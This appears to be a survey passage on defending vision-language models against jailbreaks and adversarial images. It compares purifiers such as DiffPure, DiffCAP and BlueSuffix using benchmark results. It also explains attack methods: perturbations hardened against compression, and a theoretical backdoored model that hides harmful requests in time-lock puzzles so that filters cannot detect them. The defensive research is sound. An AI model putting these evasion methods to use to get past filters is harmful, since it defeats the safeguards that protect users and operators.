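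The distinction between sanitising and detecting is also less clear in practice. The text purifier in BlueSuffix first checks whether a question is risky and copies it unchanged if not, so it contains a detector. But a false alarm leads to a reworded question instead of an immediate refusal.

Zhao and colleagues measured the cost to ordinary users with 500 harmless prompts, each paired with a harmless image. GPT-4o judged how many of LLaVA's answers properly addressed the prompt:

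| Defence | Prompts answered properly | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | – |
| DiffPure | 78.8% | 2.8 |
| BlueSuffix | 78.0% | 3.6 |
| Safety prompt | 74.8% | 6.8 |
| DiffPure and safety prompt | 74.0% | 7.6 |

BlueSuffix lost 18 good answers and DiffPure lost 14, a difference too small to tell them apart. The results still give a standard for a detector to meet. If a detector leaves accepted requests untouched and refuses a share *a* of ordinary ones at random, the share answered properly falls from 81.6% to 81.6% × (1 − *a*). To do as well as BlueSuffix in this test, the detector could wrongly refuse at most about 4.4% of ordinary requests.

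CIDER decides whether to reject a text-image pair by measuring how similar the two are in meaning, because an adversarial image can carry features related to the harmful request. A stricter threshold for rejection catches more attacks but also refuses more ordinary pairs, and each false alarm leaves the user without an answer, however good the target model is.

Zhao and colleagues say that CIDER harms performance on ordinary inputs, but they give no figure, and they tested neither CIDER nor JailGuard in their own comparison. Their criticisms of both summarise other people's work and come from the developers of a competing method. They do not show that BlueSuffix would beat a well-tuned detector on the same requests.

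### When altering is possible but detecting is not

Some theoretical work supports altering inputs instead of detecting attacks. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, precisely define and compare detection and mitigation. Mitigation means giving a correct answer despite the attack.

In their setting, a task consists of a distribution of inputs with valid outputs, and an error function h(x, y) that is 0 if y is a valid output for x and 1 if it is not. In a classification task, each input has exactly one valid output. In a generative task, it can have many. The defender and the attacker then interact in three rounds:

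1. The defender trains a model f and gives it to the attacker, but may keep some information private.
2. The attacker chooses a batch of inputs x.
3. A detecting defender returns only a flag b, where b = 1 means that the batch looks suspicious. A mitigating defender returns answers y as well as a flag.

Both sides can use only a realistic amount of computation, which in theory of this kind means polynomial time. Writing err for the average of h over a set of inputs, a successful defence must satisfy three conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

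- Correctness: the model makes few errors on ordinary inputs, err(f) ≤ ε.
- Completeness: the defender does not flag ordinary inputs.
- Soundness: whatever inputs the attacker sends, either the answers are good or the defender flags them. For detection, the answers are those of the original model, so err(x, f(x)) ≤ ε or b = 1. For mitigation, they are the defender's own, so err(x, y) ≤ ε or b = 1.

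The BlueSuffix formula has no constraint on ordinary inputs. Correctness and completeness supply one, which is needed because a defender could otherwise flag every input.

For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a detector exists if and only if a mitigating defence does. A detector becomes a mitigating defence if it returns the model's own answers along with the flag. To build a detector from a mitigating defence, the defender compares the defence's answers with the original model's and flags the batch if they differ a lot. Each input has only one valid answer, so a large difference means that many of the original model's answers must be wrong.

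A company that asks a VLM for fixed labels, such as whether an invoice is genuine, could use this construction. It would ask about both the original and the cleaned image and raise an alarm if the answers differed. This takes two calls, so a one-shot defender cannot do it.

The comparison does not work for generative tasks, because two different answers can both be valid. Gluch and Goldwasser note that a detector built this way would probably flag almost everything. JailGuard compares meanings instead of exact wording, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

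They then prove that there is a generative task for which mitigation is possible and detection is not. The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it, short proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true, and digital signatures that nobody can forge.

Each question in the task has a difficulty level. A valid answer to a question at level k must contain a proof of level at least k + √k, and the answer can itself serve as a new, harder question. Producing a proof of a given level takes about that many training examples, so a model trained on K examples can answer questions only up to about level K.

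The attacker starts with an easy question and feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until the model fails. With K = 1,000,000, this takes at most a few thousand rounds. The attacker then encrypts the question that the model could not answer and sends it, so that a detector cannot determine how hard it is. A mitigating defender does not need to know the difficulty. It collects about √K fresh examples, roughly a thousand here, which are enough to answer somewhat harder questions than the original model could, including every question that an attacker with limited data can construct.

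A sanitiser D in front of a target model F fits the general definition of mitigation, with y = F(D(x)) as the answer. But in the proof, the defender trained the model, kept private data from its training, gathered fresh examples after the attack arrived and used all of this to answer harder questions. A company using a hosted VLM can change only the input, which doesn't make the target model any more capable. The theorem shows that a defender can sometimes withstand attacks it cannot detect, but it gives no reason to expect that a diffusion model or a rewritten prompt will succeed.

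### Filters that are weaker than the model

A less encouraging result concerns defences that stand outside the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, first consider a filter that accepts or rejects prompts. They make the following assumptions:

- Some prompts lead the model to produce harmful output, and the defender does not trust the model to refuse them.
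- Ordinary users write many different prompts.
- The filter's developers can query the model during training, but the filter has no access to its internals in use.
- The filter accepts nearly all ordinary prompts.
- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a long series of steps to solve.

They then prove that for any source of ordinary prompts, there are an attacker and a model for which no such filter can tell the attacker's prompts from ordinary ones.

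The standard time-lock puzzle uses repeated squaring. Its creator picks two secret prime numbers p and q, publishes n = pq and a starting number r, and asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Without the primes, the only known method is to square t times, taking the remainder each time. The creator can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. Someone who knows n = 77 but not the primes needs ten squarings. Real puzzles use much larger primes and far more squarings.

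A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, and an attacker can use this to hide a harmful request. The attacker encrypts the request with the solution to a puzzle, then has a language model generate a prompt using the puzzle data and the encrypted request in place of the random numbers. Both look random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle, so the prompt reads like any other. The target model recovers them from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

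A fast filter does not have time to solve the puzzle. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, that the limit applies to consecutive steps, not the total amount of work. Running many checks in parallel does not help, because each squaring depends on the result of the previous one.

The notes also give three reasons for assuming the filter is weaker than the target model. If a trusted filter were as capable as the target model, the company could use the filter to answer requests. If the filter were equally capable but not trusted, someone would have to make it safe first, which is the original problem again. Finally, the proof covers only weaker filters, so it doesn't rule out an equally capable one working, although attackers might still fool it with inputs designed against it.

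The most important limitation is that the proof assumes a model built to help the attacker. The model looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside them, while answering nearly all ordinary prompts as before. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorem does not show that every deployed model can be jailbroken. This exact attack does not threaten a company whose provider trained the model honestly, but a company that cannot inspect its model cannot rule the attack out. Ball and colleagues concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptography that looked contrived have later led to real losses. They cite the theft of more than $60 million in the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform.

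The gap in ability between filter and model is more realistic than the puzzle. If a strong target model can read an encoding that a small sanitiser cannot, an attacker can put a harmful request in that encoding without help from the model's builder. It is less clear whether this applies to BlueSuffix, because its text purifier is not always the weaker model. In the tests on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the purifier was either GPT-4o or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The assumption about speed does not hold in those tests, but it would hold much better if the same Llama model filtered inputs for a current flagship model.

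Ball and colleagues also show that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the model has a public key, the attack gets past even filters that are slower and more powerful than the model, as long as they run in polynomial time. They also prove that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient output filter can distinguish from safe ones, but only for a kind of harm that is itself hard to recognise. Many answers that a company wants to block, such as plain instructions for making a weapon, are much easier to judge.

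The case closest to a sanitiser is a filter that edits prompts instead of rejecting them. The proof for this case relies on watermarking, which hides a signal in generated text so that its origin can still be identified after someone edits it. If a watermark survives every edit in some class E, such as replacing a limited number of words, then there are an attacker and a model for which harmful prompts still work after an efficient filter makes any edits from E. Roughly, the harmful request survives the filter as a watermark would.

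Whether the theorem applies to a sanitiser depends on how large E is. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that fully provable watermarking is beyond the state of the art, and a scheme that survives small changes may not survive a complete paraphrase. A sanitiser that rewrites every sentence could therefore fall outside the theorem. However, heavier rewriting is also more likely to change what an ordinary user meant, so this protection would come with worse results on clean inputs. The theorem concerns text prompts and does not cover removing pixel changes from an image.

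These results do not contradict the advantage that Gluch and Goldwasser prove for mitigation. Their defender produces the final answer and can use new data to do so, while the editing filter has to leave the answer to a model it cannot change. A one-shot sanitiser in front of a hosted VLM has the same limitation as the editing filter.

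## Removing adversarial perturbations from images

A purifier is an image sanitiser meant to remove an attacker's pixel changes before the target model receives the image. It has no copy of the original, so it can't subtract the perturbation. It alters the whole image in a way that should damage the attacker's pattern more than the content. Some purifiers use ordinary image processing, while others use a diffusion model.

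### Cheap transformations

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, use the name "cheap transformations" for fixed operations that need no trained model:

- JPEG compression splits the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step size. Lower quality settings use larger steps.
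- Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it.
- Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value with fewer levels. With 3 bits there are only 8 levels instead of 256.
- Added noise shifts each colour value by a small random amount.

Rounding can erase a small change or enlarge it. Suppose one wave pattern in a block has strength 37 and the step size is 16. JPEG rounds the strength to the nearest multiple of 16, which is 32. If the attacker raises the strength to 39, JPEG still stores 32, erasing the change. But if the attacker raises it to 41, JPEG stores 48, so compression turns a change of 4 into one of 16. Lin and colleagues calculated the share of these strengths in attacked images that JPEG would restore exactly, and compared it with the model's accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.19 on photographs containing text and 0.26 on web pages, so exact restoration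 explains little of why JPEG helps.

Bit-depth reduction also removes small changes more reliably than large ones. With 3 bits, each level covers 32 of the original values, so a change of 8 steps moves a value into the next level about a quarter of the time, whereas a change of 64 steps always moves it by two levels. Blur averages out changes that alternate between neighbouring pixels but barely affects a smooth change spread over a large area.

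Transformations that need little compute can still be very effective against an attack that was not designed to withstand them. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Seip and Hein in which JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced an attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%.

An attacker can prepare for such processing without knowing which defence is in use. While computing the perturbation, the attacker applies random compression, rescaling, noise and blur to the image, which favours changes that survive all of them. Researchers call this hardening. Websites often shrink and compress uploaded photos, so an attacker who plans to post an image has a reason to harden it anyway.

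The effect of hardening depends on the range of settings the attacker covers. Lin and colleagues attacked 126 photographs from TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in pictures, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Compressing the images at JPEG quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% against a set of attacks that included one hardened on qualities from 60 to 95. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when they added an attack hardened on qualities from 10 to 95. That was still far above the 22.8% without a defence, but some of the protection had come from the attacker not preparing for such strong compression.

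### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion purification works in four steps:

1. Choose a noise level.
2. Add random noise to the image up to that level.
3. Have a pretrained diffusion model remove the noise.
4. Send the result to the target model.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, write the second step as

x_t = √α_t · x_adv + √(1 − α_t) · ε, with ε ~ N(0, I).

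Here x_adv is the attacked image and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise level t runs from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which leaves almost nothing but noise, and α_t is the share of the image's variance that remains at level t. Fu and colleagues use the schedule α_t = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²), which keeps about 90% of the variance at t = 0.1 and about 20% at t = 0.4.

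For the third step, the diffusion model's network looks at x_t and estimates the noise in it. If the estimate is ε̂, solving the equation above for the image gives

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂) / √α_t.

Purifiers usually remove the noise over several smaller steps, with a new estimate each time.

The diffusion model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it fills in what such a picture would probably contain, which is unlikely to include an attacker's pattern. Denoised Smoothing relies on the same ability, but it also takes a vote over many copies of the image. A purifier without that vote has no certificate of robustness.

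### How much noise is enough

Diffusion models usually work on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. One step on the 0–255 scale is then 2/255, so a change of 8 steps is 16/255, or about 0.063. With α_t = 0.9, the equation shrinks this change to √0.9 × 0.063 ≈ 0.060 and adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.1 ≈ 0.316. The change is therefore about 0.19 standard deviations of the noise, so a single colour value gives very little indication of whether an attacker changed it.

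The attacker, however, changes all 196,608 values in a 256×256 image together. Suppose the attacker moves each value up or down by the full 8 steps, and a detector is given the pattern. The detector can flip the sign of every value that the attacker moved down and then add up all the values. The changes all add in the same direction, so their total grows with the number of values n. The noise partly cancels, so its total grows only with √n. The attack therefore shifts the sum by 0.19 × √196,608, or about 83 standard deviations, and the detector would find the pattern with near certainty.

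An image encoder also combines information from many pixels, though not by calculating exactly this sum. The attacker has chosen the pattern for its effect on that combination, so noise that hides every individual change can still leave part of the attack working.

Fu and colleagues prove a theorem about how much noise is sufficient for a classifier. It rearranges the certificate formula for randomised smoothing, asking for the noise that protects against a given perturbation instead of the perturbation that a given noise covers. With the noise measured relative to the remaining image, the condition is

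√((1 − α_t) / α_t) > 2‖δ‖₂ / (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where ‖δ‖₂ is the size of the perturbation over the whole image, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the classifier gives a noisy clean image the right label and the most likely wrong one.

The example perturbation has ‖δ‖₂ ≈ 27.8. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the left side must exceed about 21.7, which leaves only 0.2% of the image's variance. No classifier would be right 90% of the time on such an image, so the condition cannot be met in practice. The theorem also assumes that the right label stays the most likely one at every noise level up to t = 1, where almost nothing of the image remains. The theorem supports the idea that noise can drown out a perturbation, but the noise levels actually used are justified by experiments.

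The experiments show why the level is a compromise. Lin and colleagues purified pages from a simulated web shop at several fixed levels. The attacked pages each had a product photo altered by up to 64/255. The share of variance in the table follows from the schedule above.

| Noise level t | Variance kept | Clean cost in percentage points | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 99% | 0.4 | 27.1% |
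| 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 15.5 | 81.7% |

Up to t = 0.3, more noise makes the model more robust but less accurate on clean pages. At t = 0.4, the purifier destroys so much of the picture that accuracy under attack seems to fall too, although with only 60 attacked pages the drop could be chance. The diffusion model can only guess at the lost detail, and while its guess is usually good enough for the texture of a sofa, it may get the third digit of a price wrong.

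### DiffPure and its fixed noise level

Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, the image purifier in BlueSuffix, in 2022 to protect image classifiers. Earlier purifiers used other generative models, and Fu and colleagues attribute much of those purifiers' weakness to the models they used. DiffPure uses one noise level for every image. For perturbations that limit how much each pixel can change, its developers tuned this level to t = 0.075, which keeps about 94% of the image's variance on the schedule above.

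Developers of later purifiers often compare their methods with DiffPure. Fu and colleagues tested it with LLaVA-1.5 on 500 images per benchmark. The attackers had access to the model's gradients but did not know about the defence. For captions, the score is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. For TextVQA, it is the percentage of correct answers. JPEG-DL is a version of JPEG compression with trainable settings, and DiffCAP is Fu and colleagues' own purifier.

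| Defence | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 16/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 77.2 | 5.0 | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 100.0 | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 109.7 | 28.3% | 28.9% |

With DiffPure, captions were almost as good under attack as on clean images, even at 16/255, where JPEG-DL no longer helped. DiffPure also did much better than defences that need more access to the model. The best of four adversarially trained replacements for LLaVA's image encoder scored only 40.9 at 4/255.

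DiffPure did far more harm on questions about text, cutting accuracy on clean images from 37.1% to 20.9%. Under attack with the smaller perturbation budget of 2/255, accuracy was 27.2% with JPEG-DL and 22.0% with DiffPure. When Zhao and colleagues tested DiffPure on harmless general prompts for BlueSuffix, it lowered LLaVA's score by only 2.8 percentage points. A company whose users photograph receipts or labels should therefore measure the accuracy loss on its own clean images rather than rely on a figure from general prompts.

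DiffPure also changes an image more than the attacker does. Fu and colleagues compared purified images with the originals using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel error. On one set of caption images, DiffPure's ratio was 24.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 16 steps on the 0–255 scale. The attacker had changed each value by at most 4. The purified image still worked better than the attacked one, because only the attacker had aimed the changes at the target model's encoder. The model's output depends less on the size of an error than on how the error alters the features that the encoder extracts.

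### Choosing the noise level for each image

A fixed level may be too low for a strong attack and needlessly high for a weak one. DiffCAP instead adds noise in small steps and stops when the image seems to have settled:

1. Compute the image's embedding with an encoder.
2. Add a little noise, increasing t by 0.01.
3. Compute the embedding of the noisier image.
4. Compare the two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
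5. If the similarity is at least 0.96, stop and remove the noise with the diffusion model. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The idea is that an adversarial perturbation is fragile. While it still controls the image's embedding, a little noise can change that embedding a lot. Once noise has overwhelmed the perturbation, adding more should change the embedding less.

To find the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarity scores of the two groups looked statistically alike, then took the average score. The result hardly depended on the choice of images or encoder, ranging from 0.956 to 0.967 across five versions of CLIP, a widely used open model that matches images with text. The defender can run CLIP on its own computers, so the rule needs no access to the target model and adds no calls to it. CLIPure, a competing method, cleans CLIP's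 embedding instead of the pixels. A company cannot use it with a typical hosted model, because the API accepts images, not embeddings. CLIPure also scored only 3.4 at 4/255 in Fu and colleagues' caption test.

DiffCAP beat DiffPure in every column of the table, mostly because it added less noise and so kept more detail. Its typical pixel error on the same caption images was about 9 steps, against DiffPure's 16. But it still lowered accuracy on clean TextVQA images by 8.8 percentage points, losing about a quarter of the correct answers. For attack budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues also set a minimum noise level of 0.04 that the stopping rule does not choose, although a real defender would not know the attacker's budget.

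The DiffCAP paper also tests its purifier against a jailbreak. The test used an attack by Qi and colleagues with a budget of 16/255 and sent 40 harmful prompts to the open model MiniGPT-4. With an ordinary image, the model gave harmful answers to 16 of them. The adversarial image raised this to 24, and DiffCAP lowered it to 14. With only 40 prompts, 14 and 16 are effectively the same. DiffCAP removed the adversarial image's effect but did not stop the model from answering harmful prompts that it would have answered with an ordinary image.

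The attack in that test used the model's own gradients. To test attacks that lacked this access, Fu and colleagues measured how closely MiniGPT-4's description of an altered picture matched a false caption chosen by the attacker. For perturbations computed on a surrogate model, the average similarity was 0.730 without a defence and 0.465 with DiffCAP. It was 0.419 for clean pictures, so DiffCAP removed most of the effect.

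### Training a purifier on examples of attacks

Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *CODEFEND*, trained a diffusion model on pairs of attacked and clean images, whereas DiffPure and DiffCAP use diffusion models trained without attacked images. They started from InstructPix2Pix, which edits a picture according to a written instruction, and instructed it to remove adversarial noise while preserving the original details.

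The model works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, instead of on the pixels. For each training pair, the developers add noise ε to the latent of the clean image to get z_t. The network receives z_t, the noise level t, the latent E(x_adv) of the attacked image and the instruction c, and has to predict the noise. Training minimises the average squared error:

L = E‖ε − U(z_t, t, E(x_adv), c)‖².

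This teaches the network how an attacked image differs from its clean original. The network also receives the attacked image without added noise, which probably helps it keep fine detail. However, this image also contains the attacker's pattern.

The training was essential. It raised the similarity between the encoder's features for the purified and clean images from 0.50 with the original InstructPix2Pix to 0.84.

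CoDefend, the complete defence, also adds a short generated text before the user's question. The purifier alone damaged captions of clean images at most about half as much as DiffPure did. It lowered the similarity between image and caption by 4.4% to 5.9%, depending on the model, while DiffPure lowered it by 9.7% to 16.5%.

When attackers tried to make the model produce a particular wrong description, DiffPure and CoDefend's purifier both reduced their success rate to 0% in every test. CoDefend's purifier better preserved the model's ability to answer questions. Under the attack that Dong and colleagues developed against Google's Bard in 2023, the open model BLIP-2 answered 31.3% of questions correctly without a defence, 46.9% with DiffPure and 62.5% with CoDefend's purifier. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 32 images, in which case the gap between the two purifiers would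 be five images.

A purifier trained on known attacks might fail on new ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a version only on images from the Bard attack and tested it on three other attacks. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Attack and model | No defence | DiffPure | CoDefend purifier | Purifier and added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack, BLIP | 53.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% | 82.7% |
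| Transfer attack, BLIP-2 | 37.1% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| Transfer attack, MiniGPT-4 | 66.9% | 76.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| VLAttack, BLIP | 50.4% | 44.5% | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| BSA, BLIP | 61.8% | 50.4% | 64.1% | 56.5% |

The trained purifier never did worse than no defence, but DiffPure did worse than no defence in three of the five tests, so DiffPure's damage to the picture sometimes outweighed its benefit. The trained purifier's advantage over no defence was as small as 2 points in two tests, however, and DiffPure did slightly better than it on MiniGPT-4. The added text made the results worse in three of the five tests. The target models date from 2022 and 2023, and the attackers did not adapt to the purifier, so the results do not establish how well such a purifier would protect a current model.

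### Small text and full-size images

Most pretrained diffusion models used for purification work at a fixed size, often 256×256 pixels, so many purifiers first shrink each picture to that size. A classifier can usually still recognise a dog in the smaller picture. But if a photograph is 1,024 pixels wide, letters 20 pixels tall shrink to 5 pixels and may become unreadable before the purifier adds any noise.

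Lin and colleagues studied this problem with inputs like those that agents receive. Their target model was Qwen3-VL-8B, and their tasks were TextVQA and the simulated web shop. In the web shop, the model sees a 960×540-pixel page with five products and has to choose the one named in the search box. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product so that the model picks it instead.

The purifiers ran on overlapping tiles of 256×256 pixels, spaced 224 pixels apart, and the tile edges were blended to avoid visible seams. This keeps the image at full resolution while giving the diffusion model the input size it requires.

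Their main test used the Divide-and-Conquer purifier, which Pei and colleagues published in 2025. It adds more noise (t = 0.4) to the image regions a vision model responds to most strongly and less (t = 0.2) to the rest. Lin and colleagues made a version with four denoising steps instead of 200, which was about as accurate and took a small fraction of the time.

On clean TextVQA images, this fast version lowered the score by 4.0 percentage points when it processed the image in tiles and by 35.7 points when it shrank the image to 256×256, as the original method does. On the web-shop pages, where the model only needs to recognise a product in a photo, the drop was 3.0 points with tiles and 16.5 points with shrinking.

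Tiling also did better than shrinking on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the loss from tiling was no longer low. Shrinking lowered the TextVQA score by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than tiling, so tiling must have lowered it by about 26.5 points. Even if a purifier can be placed in front of any model, its loss on clean images has to be measured separately for each one.

### The accuracy of a single purified copy

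The 4.0-point figure also depends on a vote. Diffusion purification is random, so two purified copies of the same photograph can differ. A blurred 8 may look like an 8 in one copy and a 3 in the next. Lin and colleagues made 20 purified copies, had the model answer the question on each, and took the most common answer. With a hosted model, that takes 20 calls per question, which a one-shot defender cannot make.

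They also scored four copies separately, without combining their answers, and averaged the scores to estimate what a defender can expect from one copy. On this measure, the score on clean images fell by 10.8 points (95% interval 6.9 to 14.9), compared with 11.4 points for the original 200-step purifier. A defender who purifies each image once should therefore expect to lose about 11 points on this task, nearly three times the headline figure.

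The comparison between tiling and shrinking needs the same correction. The 35.7-point loss from shrinking came from a vote over eight copies, so a single shrunken copy would probably lose more. Unless voting made the shrunken version's answers worse, a single shrunken copy would lose at least 24.9 points more than a single tiled copy, which loses 10.8.

DiffCAP and SSNI, a purifier that estimates a separate noise level for each image, reduced accuracy on clean images less in this study. On TextVQA, DiffCAP caused no measurable drop and SSNI caused a drop of 2.8 points, but these results also came from voting, over eight copies for DiffCAP and ten for SSNI. Fu and colleagues had found that DiffCAP lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on the same benchmark with an older model.

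### Accuracy against a grey-box attacker

For the web-shop attacks, Lin and colleagues assumed a grey-box attacker, who knows the target model and the task but not the defence. The perturbation budget was 64/255, about a quarter of the full pixel range. Changes of this size are visible, but two people who checked the altered photos identified the products at least as accurately as in clean ones. The strongest attacks were hardened against compression, rescaling, noise and blur.

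For a fair comparison, Lin and colleagues tested the fast Divide-and-Conquer purifier against JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and added noise, using only settings that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did. The table shows the share of 60 attacked pages on which the model still chose the right product.

| Defence | Clean cost in percentage points | Accuracy under hardened attacks |
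|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 85.0% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% |
| Bit depth of 3 | 3.0 | 40.0% |
| Added noise, 8/255 | 2.5 | 33.8% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 31.7% |

The purifier beat the best low-compute transformation by 45 points (95% interval 31 to 56) when both reduced performance on clean inputs equally. The result was similar on a separate set of 273 pages, where the purifier scored 83.2% and the transformations at most 44.0% under the worst of all the attacks on each page. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 78.3% and 28.3%. JPEG compression at quality 10 did much better than at quality 60, but it reduced performance on clean inputs by more than twice as much.

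Ordinary web processing narrows the gap. When Lin and colleagues halved the size of the attacked photo, compressed it at quality 75 and enlarged it again, the attack's success on the undefended model fell from 62% to 52%. After this processing, accuracy was 90.8% with the purifier and at most 68.3% with the transformations that take little compute.

The attacks were computed on the same model that the purifier protected. In this respect the test was harder than what most companies with a hosted model face, because their attackers would have to compute attacks on a different model and rely on them transferring. An attacker who also knows the defence is a greater threat and can lower the purifier's accuracy under attack to 57.5%.

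The test was easier in another respect. Lin and colleagues averaged the model's scores, called logits, for the five product numbers over four purified copies, then picked the highest. A company could do the same by making four calls to an API that returns log-probabilities for all five numbers, but not with a single call that returns only text. Lin and colleagues give no accuracy under attack for a single copy, so the 85.0% is probably somewhat too high for a one-shot defender.

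### Guessing where and how strong the attack is

Given the location and strength of an attack, a purifier could change only the attacked parts of an image and add just enough noise. Divide-and-Conquer estimates which regions are important, while SSNI and DiffCAP choose a noise level for each image. On the attacked web-shop pages, none of these estimates improved on a fixed noise level.

Lin and colleagues removed the map of important regions from the Divide-and-Conquer purifier, so the whole page got the lower noise level. Accuracy under the worst attack on each page fell from 87.5% to 84.2%, a difference within the margin of error, and clean accuracy barely changed. On the separate set of pages, the difference was 1.6 points, also within the margin of error.

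A fixed noise level of t = 0.175, chosen to match SSNI's loss of accuracy on clean inputs, kept 75.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 56.7% for SSNI. SSNI used an average level of only 0.048 on the attacked pages. It estimates how unusual an image is, but a smooth, visible change in a photo can resemble ordinary content. On such photos, its estimate was only about 1% higher than on the clean versions.

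DiffCAP did little better than no defence on these pages, although it had been very effective in the tests by Fu and colleagues. An implementation error is unlikely to be the cause, because Lin and colleagues had first reproduced the method's published results on two image classification benchmarks. They also tried five versions of the stopping rule, some with thresholds tuned on attacked images, and none kept more than 35% accuracy. The hardening probably defeats the stopping rule itself. DiffCAP assumes that a perturbation is fragile, so it stops when noise no longer changes the embedding much. But a perturbation optimised to survive noise can keep the embedding stable while it is still wrong.

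The failure is less severe with small budgets. On TextVQA at 8/255, DiffCAP raised accuracy under attack from 22.8% to 60.6%, but SSNI reached 84.7% and the Divide-and-Conquer purifier 87.6%.

Even if a defender knew exactly which parts of an image had been attacked, purifying only those parts would not preserve much clean accuracy. Lin and colleagues found that an attacker gains most by altering the part of an image on which the answer depends. In TextVQA photographs, changes limited to the strokes of the letters succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 5% for changes to an equally large area without text. Purifying only the parts with text lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the whole photograph, and purifying everything else barely lowered it.

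## Rewriting the text prompt and adding a defensive suffix

Cleaning an image does not remove a harmful request from the accompanying text, so BlueSuffix combines its image purifier with two components that work on text.

### One request through BlueSuffix

Suppose an attacker sends a picture with an adversarial perturbation and asks for instructions for a fraud, disguised as research for a novel. BlueSuffix processes the request in four steps:

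1. DiffPure adds noise to the picture and removes it again, which should damage the perturbation.
2. GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct rewrites the question so that the target model can recognise the fraud more easily. This component is called the text purifier.
3. A fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads the rewritten question and writes a suffix of fixed length.
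4. The company's software joins the question and the suffix and sends them to the target model with the cleaned picture.

The target model receives (x̂_v, x̂_t ∥ s), where x̂_v is the cleaned image, x̂_t is the rewritten text, s is the suffix, and ∥ joins two pieces of text. Zhao and colleagues trained only the suffix generator and used existing models for the other two components. In their examples, the suffix reminds the target model of a possible problem if the request is harmful, and leads into an answer if it is harmless.

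### The detector inside the text purifier

The text purifier follows a fixed template. The language model first checks whether the question hides a security or ethical risk. If it finds none, it returns the question unchanged. Otherwise, it identifies the risk and rewrites the question so that the target model should detect the risk and refuse. The template also lists disguises to consider, such as a misleading context or a claimed educational purpose.

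BlueSuffix's text purifier has to decide whether a request is harmful, as a detector would, although Zhao and colleagues say that BlueSuffix is not meant to act as one. If the purifier misses a harmful request, the request goes through unchanged, and only the suffix and the target model's own training can stop it. If the purifier mistakes an ordinary question for a harmful one, it replaces the question with one designed to get a refusal.

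They also say the rewriting preserves the question's meaning. In one printed example, the new text repeats the jailbreak prompt and then stresses that it may contain a malicious request. Nothing has been removed, so the result is closer to a warning about one particular request than to a cleaned version of it.

GPT-4o rated how closely the processed prompts matched the meaning of the originals on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 4.82 with GPT-4o as the text purifier and 4.87 with Llama. However, a pair gets the top score if its "major idea or context is similar or shared", so a question with a warning attached would easily qualify. All the prompts also came from MM-SafetyBench, a set of 1,680 questions on 13 unsafe topics, so the scores don't show what happens to a harmless question after a false alarm.

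Using Llama or GPT-4o as the text purifier made little difference overall. Against BAP, the attack that alters both image and text, the attack success rate on LLaVA was 4.98% with Llama and 4.65% with GPT-4o. On MiniGPT-4 it was 6.16% with Llama and 9.37% with GPT-4o, and on Gemini both rates were below 1%. A company could therefore run the text purifier on its own hardware instead of paying for a second commercial model. The two models differed more on individual topics. On LLaVA, 15.9% of the malware prompts succeeded with Llama and 9.1% with GPT-4o, while for hate speech the rates were 0.6% and 7.4%.

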